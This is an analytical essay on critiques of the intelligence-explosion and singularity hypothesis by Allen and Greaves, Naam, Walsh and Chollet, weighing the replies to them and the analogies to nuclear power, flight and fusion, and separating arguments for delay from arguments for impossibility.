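Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves wrote *The Singularity Isn't Near* in 2011 to answer Kurzweil, who expected a singularity around 2045. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015) breaks their argument into steps. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and people could get that software by understanding the brain in detail, duplicating a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought none of these would work by 2045.

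They expected neuroscience to be too slow because discoveries come irregularly and each one reveals more complexity to explain, which is the complexity brake. Copying a brain wouldn't avoid this, since a scan doesn't show how the parts behave. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* recounts their comparison to simulating a bird's flight, which would take more than a complete diagram of its anatomy. They thought AI research was also far from the goal and subject to the same brake.

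Allen and Greaves dispute how soon the singularity could happen. In a passage that *Existential risk from AI* reproduces, they "suppose this kind of singularity might one day occur" but expect it to be a very long way off. If they were right about neuroscience, the singularity would come later but might be just as fast.

In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen didn't seem to have read the book he was criticising. He argued that the brain is simpler than it looks, because its design has to fit into a genome that compresses to about 50 million bytes. He also cited a government report on a planning problem that computers could solve 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for about 43,000.

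The planning problem shows that software can improve faster than hardware, at least on one well-studied task. The genome argument is weaker because a short recipe can produce something very hard to understand, and Allen and Greaves were asking how long understanding would take. *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (Lincoln Cannon, 2011) questions whether anyone needs to understand the brain, since people can scan and simulate systems they don't understand.

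Allen and Greaves were right about neuroscience. Megha Sehgal, one of the neuroscientists in Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Will We Ever Understand the Brain?*, says that researchers barely understand how a single neuron computes information. But developers didn't need a detailed theory of human thought to build today's models, which they trained on huge amounts of data.

The facts about neuroscience held up, but they were never strong evidence about AI, because slow progress in neuroscience was to be expected whether or not AI was going to arrive by another route. The prediction that there will be no singularity by 2045 could still come true, but it has lost its main support. The complexity brake might still apply to AI research itself, as Lambert believes, which would affect the pace as well as the date. Only measurements of the returns to AI research can settle whether it does.

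### Naam's square

Naam's 2014 critique, *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* (later updated), is about speed. Naam said digital minds were possible, but that it was almost certainly wrong to expect a "hard takeoff", in which AI builds ever better AI in the blink of an eye. His main reason was that most interesting problems get harder much faster than they get bigger. For example, molecules were still hard to simulate, although computing power per dollar had increased trillions-fold since computational chemistry began in the 1950s. Even the fastest approximate methods needed four times as much work for a system twice as large.

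Naam supposed, by analogy, that designing intelligence is equally hard, so that building a mind of intelligence y takes effort proportional to y². If a human team with a combined intelligence of 1 builds an AI of intelligence 2, a designer of intelligence x can build a system of intelligence 2√x in the same time. The first AI builds a successor of intelligence 2.83, which builds one of 3.36, which builds one of 3.67. The series approaches 4 but never reaches it, so none of the first AI's descendants is ever twice as intelligent as it was.

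(In the original article, the AI could only build a successor 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. The essayist Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, objected that it could do better by copying itself. The updated figures don't have this problem.)

The arithmetic is right, but the ceiling exists only because each generation gets the same time and the same computers. If the AI can take longer, it can always build a successor twice as intelligent as itself, though each doubling takes twice as long as the last. Intelligence then rises in a straight line, with no ceiling. If computing power doubles with every generation, intelligence eventually does too. In his follow-up article, Naam acknowledged that his graphs left out such hardware gains. His assumption about difficulty therefore limits the pace of progress, which is what he set out to show, but it doesn't keep AI close to human level.

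The assumption may not even limit the pace. If an AI twice as intelligent could do four times as much design work, the two squares would cancel out and each generation would be twice as intelligent as the last. Nobody had measured either quantity in 2014. A post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) concluded more modestly that diminishing returns in machine design are very plausible, which casts doubt on Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. One can't conclude much more than that without measurements. Naam's 2026 estimate of the strength of the feedback loop is a better argument because it is based on measurements.

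Protein folding was one of his examples of a very hard problem. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the structures of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments. It learned from more than 100,000 structures that scientists had already worked out, instead of simulating the physics step by step.

AlphaFold refutes the example of protein folding, but not the argument it was meant to support. Simulating folding exactly is as hard as ever, but biologists mostly wanted to know proteins' structures, and there was an easier way to predict them. There may also be an easier way to design intelligence, but AlphaFold doesn't show that there is. AlphaFold also depended on decades of slow laboratory work, the kind of bottleneck sceptics expect in AI research.

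### Intel and incentives

Naam also pointed to companies that are already more capable than any individual and work on improving themselves. Intel uses tens of thousands of people and a vast number of processors to design better processors, which then help design the next ones. This has helped sustain Moore's law, but the doubling time has stayed roughly constant.

Intel's use of computers to design better chips shows that a feedback loop can run for decades without exploding. But if people do most of the thinking at Intel, we would expect that whether or not an explosion is coming. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky proposed testing the strength of the loop by imagining that Intel's engineers had to use ten-year-old computers. He doubted that Moore's law would slow to a crawl, whereas an investor who lived on compound interest would suffer badly if limited to the income of ten years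 earlier. A commenter replied that modern chips are too complex to design without computers. Both could be right, because engineers can need computers without working twice as fast on computers that are twice as fast. Intel is therefore weak evidence about a loop in which the machines do the thinking.

Naam also thought there was little incentive to build sentient AI, since nobody wants a self-driving car that has its own opinions. William Hertling (2014), in *The Singularity Is Still Closer Than It Appears*, replied that billions of dollars were already going into general AI and that customers would want software with initiative. Hertling was right about the investment, and Naam may be right that few people want sentience, but an AI doesn't need to be sentient to improve other AI systems.

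Hertling agreed with Naam that there would be no hard takeoff. He imagined an AI so large that it needs 10,000 computers and can test only one improvement at a time. If it tests 1,000 ideas and each takes 12 hours to train and check, one round of improvement takes 1.4 years. But he expected hardware to keep improving, so that after twenty years the same AI would run on a single computer and there could be a civilisation of such AIs. He called that "very much a singularity", so he and Naam disagreed about the term but largely agreed about the pace.

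### What complexity theory leaves open

Some people go much further than Naam and conclude that AI will never be able to do much more than people can. In Gwern's summary of their argument, most important tasks belong to classes of problem that quickly become intractable as they grow, so even the best AI can solve only slightly larger problems than people can. It therefore gets only slightly greater rewards, which have only small effects in the long run.

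If this were right, the ceiling would be close to human level, and no amount of extra time would help. Gwern argues that nearly every step in the argument is weak. Complexity theory usually describes how hard it is to find an exact answer in the worst case, but real tasks rarely require an exact answer or a solution to the worst case. In the travelling salesman problem, for example, programs have found a route through 1,904,711 cities that is within 0.05 per cent of the shortest possible.

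Small advantages can also have large effects. In 2016 the best chess program had a rating of 3358, against 2882 for Magnus Carlsen at his peak. This gap gives the program an expected score of 94 per cent in each game and, if there are no draws, about a 99.8 per cent chance of winning a five-game match. People have about 1,200 times as many neurons as mice. Each extra neuron probably helped less than the one before, but together they were enough for people to take over the planet.

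These are good reasons to think that complexity doesn't limit AI to near human level, but they tell us much less about how long it would take to go far beyond it. Gwern answers the problem of rising difficulty by arguing that a powerful AI can get more computing power. It would then have to wait for factories and power stations, as in the practical objections. Gwern has therefore answered the claim that AI can't go far beyond people, but not Naam's doubts about speed.

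### Superhuman AI without a runaway

In 2016 the AI researcher Toby Walsh predicted that superhuman AI was 30 or 40 years away. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), he gave six reasons to doubt that its intelligence would then grow explosively. His critique allows for superintelligence but disputes how fast AI would improve, and therefore whether an intelligence explosion will ever happen.

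| Walsh's argument | What it would change | Its main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| A dog that thinks faster still can't play chess | Rules out an explosion from speed alone | Developers can improve the design as well |
| Human intelligence isn't a special tipping point | When a rise would start | Walsh allows that another level might be one |
| Being good at tasks differs from being good at improving how one learns | Whether the loop starts | AI has begun to help improve learning methods |
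| Each improvement may be smaller than the last | Pace or ceiling | Depends on how fast the gains shrink |
| Intelligence may have natural limits | Ceiling | Nobody knows how far above people they are |
| Computers can't solve some problems well | Ceiling on those problems | An explosion doesn't require solving them |

None of these shows that an explosion is impossible, and Walsh claims only that it is "improbable". His way of arguing is fair, because a single serious obstacle would be enough to prevent a runaway. But he gives little evidence of how large each obstacle is, and that can determine whether an explosion happens. For example, he says that if each improvement is half as large as the last, a system will never more than double its intelligence. That is true if the first improvement is 50 per cent. If the first one made the system ten times as intelligent, the same halving would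 let it reach nearly 19 times its original level.

Walsh thought one of the strongest arguments against an intelligence explosion was the difference between getting better at a task and getting better at learning. In 2016 deep learning was rapidly improving at recognising speech and images, but this did nothing to improve deep learning itself. People had to find every improvement to the algorithms. He compared this with human learning, where people find it much easier to improve at one task than at learning in general.

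That is no longer the case, since AI now does some of Anthropic's research and, in METR's judgement, has helped to speed it up. Walsh's distinction still matters, because models did poorly when Epoch AI asked them to invent a training method. But AI has begun to close the gap he described, so his argument now looks like a reason to expect delay.

His main prediction is still open, because one year of faster progress at one company isn't enough to test it. If AI becomes superhuman in all areas while its rate of improvement stays roughly constant, he will have been right that there would be no runaway, even though he was wrong about who would write the code.

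### Chollet's bottlenecks

The AI researcher François Chollet made the boldest claim of the four in the title of his 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He mainly argued that intelligence depends on its surroundings. A brilliant person who grows up in the jungle doesn't invent physics, because most human problem-solving ability lies in books, tools, institutions and other people. On this view, civilisation builds AI, and no single AI could replace civilisation in building the next one.

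He supported this with one objection in principle, the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no problem-solving method beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky answered the essay point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). His example was a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next toss a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) of being heads. After 150 heads and 75 tails, this is about two thirds. The rule can learn any bias, so it is more general than a rule that always gives 73 per cent. If the coin is fair, Laplace's rule gains nothing but loses very little.

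The theorem gives every possible world equal weight, including those in which the past is no guide to the future. Our world isn't one of them, so the theorem doesn't rule out an AI that is much better than people at the problems that actually arise.

Chollet's other arguments are about pace. He wrote that "contingent bottlenecks", diminishing returns and counter-reactions keep self-improving systems from growing exponentially in practice. Science builds on its own results, for example, but he thought it had made only linear progress, with physics advancing about as much in 1950–2000 as in 1900–1950. In an interview, AI Podcast's *François Chollet*, he compared bottlenecks to the friction a device meets in the air. The comparison suits a claim about pace better than one about impossibility. Air resistance rises steeply with speed, but a vehicle with a thousand times the power can still go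 about ten times as fast.

Chollet claimed that no complex real system grows exponentially, and Yudkowsky gave a good counterexample, world economic output. But an economy that grows by 3 per cent a year takes 23 years to double, so the example gives little support for an explosion. In *On the Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017) agreed with Chollet that intelligence alone doesn't explain why some people have changed history. But he thought that science had been accelerating, because scientists use its results to build better tools.

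Even if Chollet was right that scientific progress has been linear, one would have expected that record in 2017 whether or not an explosion was coming. Human researchers had done nearly all of the work, and nobody can copy a human researcher or give one a larger brain. The record is better evidence that research gets harder than that AI systems doing research couldn't keep up with the difficulty.

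Their most important disagreement was over whether brains limit AI research. Chollet wrote that brains had never been a significant bottleneck. Yudkowsky imagined researchers who think a thousand times faster and guessed that progress might be only 50 times faster, because they would still have to wait for computers. That guess implies that only about 2 per cent of the work can't be sped up by thinking faster.

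The evidence from Anthropic suggests both of them were wrong. If its engineers are four times as productive and AI makes the company's progress about 1.6 times as fast, roughly half the work hasn't sped up, and even infinitely fast thinking would only double the pace. If the engineers exaggerated and are only twice as productive, a quarter of the work hasn't sped up, and infinitely fast thinking could at most quadruple the pace. Brains were clearly a bottleneck, but other bottlenecks are much larger than Yudkowsky guessed. Those other bottlenecks may shrink as AI learns to do more of the work.

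Yudkowsky also mentioned a game in which Garry Kasparov played against thousands of people who discussed their moves online. Kasparov won, which suggests that one very good mind can beat a large and badly coordinated group. This counts against Chollet's view that civilisation will always outdo any single agent, but also against the expectation that a million copies of an AI will do a million times the work of one.

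Chollet is still pursuing AI that improves itself. According to The Decoder, his laboratory, Ndea, is trying to build systems that learn from experience and speed up science. This is consistent with his essay, which predicted that AI would contribute to progress without causing an explosion. The bottlenecks he describes may prevent an explosion, but they don't justify the word "impossibility".

### Atoms, aeroplanes and fusion

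Supporters of the hypothesis often cite experts who called something impossible shortly before somebody did it. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford said that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". He was right about the method physicists then used, which was to fire particles at atoms. So few particles hit a nucleus that the process used far more energy than it released. Leo Szilard read a report of the speech and soon thought of a chain reaction, in which each nucleus releases the neutrons that split the next. Nine years later, physicists had a reactor running in Chicago.

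The obstacle that Rutherford described applied to one method, and the chain reaction removed it. But Szilard's idea needed a nucleus that releases more than one neutron when a neutron splits it. Uranium does this, but most elements don't. If uranium didn't either, Rutherford might have been right. Researchers measure feedback strength to find out whether AI research can sustain a similar chain reaction.

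The astronomer Simon Newcomb made a mathematical argument against flying machines in 1901. Doubling every dimension of a machine multiplies its weight by eight but its wing area by only four, so each square metre of wing has to carry twice the load. He thought carrying even one person would require a new metal or a new force. In October 1903 he suggested that people might never solve the problem of flight, and the Wright brothers flew that December.

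Newcomb's rule about size is still true. But lift rises with the square of speed, so a machine that flies 41 per cent faster can carry twice the load on the same wing. The petrol engine made those speeds possible, which is why Hertling suggested in 2014 that AI might just need an equivalent of that engine. Like Newcomb, Naam described how difficulty grows with size but could not show that nothing could compensate for it.

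Fusion power is the opposite case. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control fusion within two decades. More than seventy years later, no power station runs on it. In 2022 an American laboratory got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light, but the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid.

The arguments that practical obstacles only delay an intelligence explosion all apply to fusion power. The Sun proves that fusion is possible, there are several routes to it, and the rewards would be enormous. Nobody has found a law of nature that forbids a fusion power station. Yet anyone who made plans in 1955 assuming the obstacles were "only practical" would have waited a lifetime. Michael Shermer's *In the Year 9595* applies an old joke about fusion to the singularity, predicting that the singularity is ten years away "and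 always will be".

An AI that is half as good as a researcher can already do some of the research needed to improve AI, whereas a fusion reactor that half works doesn't help anyone design the next one. This makes a seventy-year delay less likely for AI, but still possible, because the help might be too weak to prevent one.

### The sceptics people remember

Rutherford and Newcomb are poor evidence about how often sceptics are wrong, because people remember them for being wrong. The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom Walsh quotes, listed technologies that futurists promised in his childhood but that never arrived: domed cities, jet-pack commuting, underwater cities, mile-high buildings and nuclear-powered cars. Some people presumably doubted each of these at the time, but hardly anyone can name those sceptics.

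Suppose people propose a hundred technologies, each has one prominent sceptic, and twenty arrive. Twenty per cent of the sceptics were then wrong. If people remember fifteen of the twenty who were wrong and only four of the eighty who were right, 79 per cent of the sceptics they remember were wrong.

Pinker's list has the opposite bias, since he chose only technologies that failed. To learn how often sceptics are right, someone would have to collect predictions before their outcomes were known. Even then, the sceptics' average success rate would matter less than whether AI resembles the technologies that succeeded.

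His list does show that a practical obstacle can last indefinitely. No law of physics forbids nuclear-powered cars, and Ford showed a model of one in the late 1950s. Engineers never solved the problems of shielding and crashes, and drivers had petrol, so there was little reason to keep trying.

### Two opposite mistakes

Separating delay from impossibility guards against treating a reason for delay as proof that something can't happen. Newcomb made this mistake when he concluded from the weight of large machines that people might never fly, and Chollet made it when he put "impossibility" in the title of an essay about bottlenecks. Readers can also make it when they cite Allen and Greaves as if they had ruled out a singularity.

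The other mistake is to dismiss a critique because its obstacles are only practical. In 2011 the physicist Michio Kaku listed six "roadblocks" to the singularity, starting with the possibility that Moore's law would slow or stop around 2020–2025. He also expected that reverse engineering the brain would take until late in the century. Cannon, in *Speculating Around Speculative Singularity Roadblocks* (2011), replied that even if people had underestimated the brain's complexity by a few orders of magnitude, exponential progress would make up the difference in decades, not centuries.

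Like Vinge's estimates of the gap between computers and brains, this depends on computers continuing to double in power. Kaku's first roadblock was that the doublings might slow down. If each one took ten years, an error of three orders of magnitude would delay the brain project by a century. If they stopped, nobody could say when it would finish.
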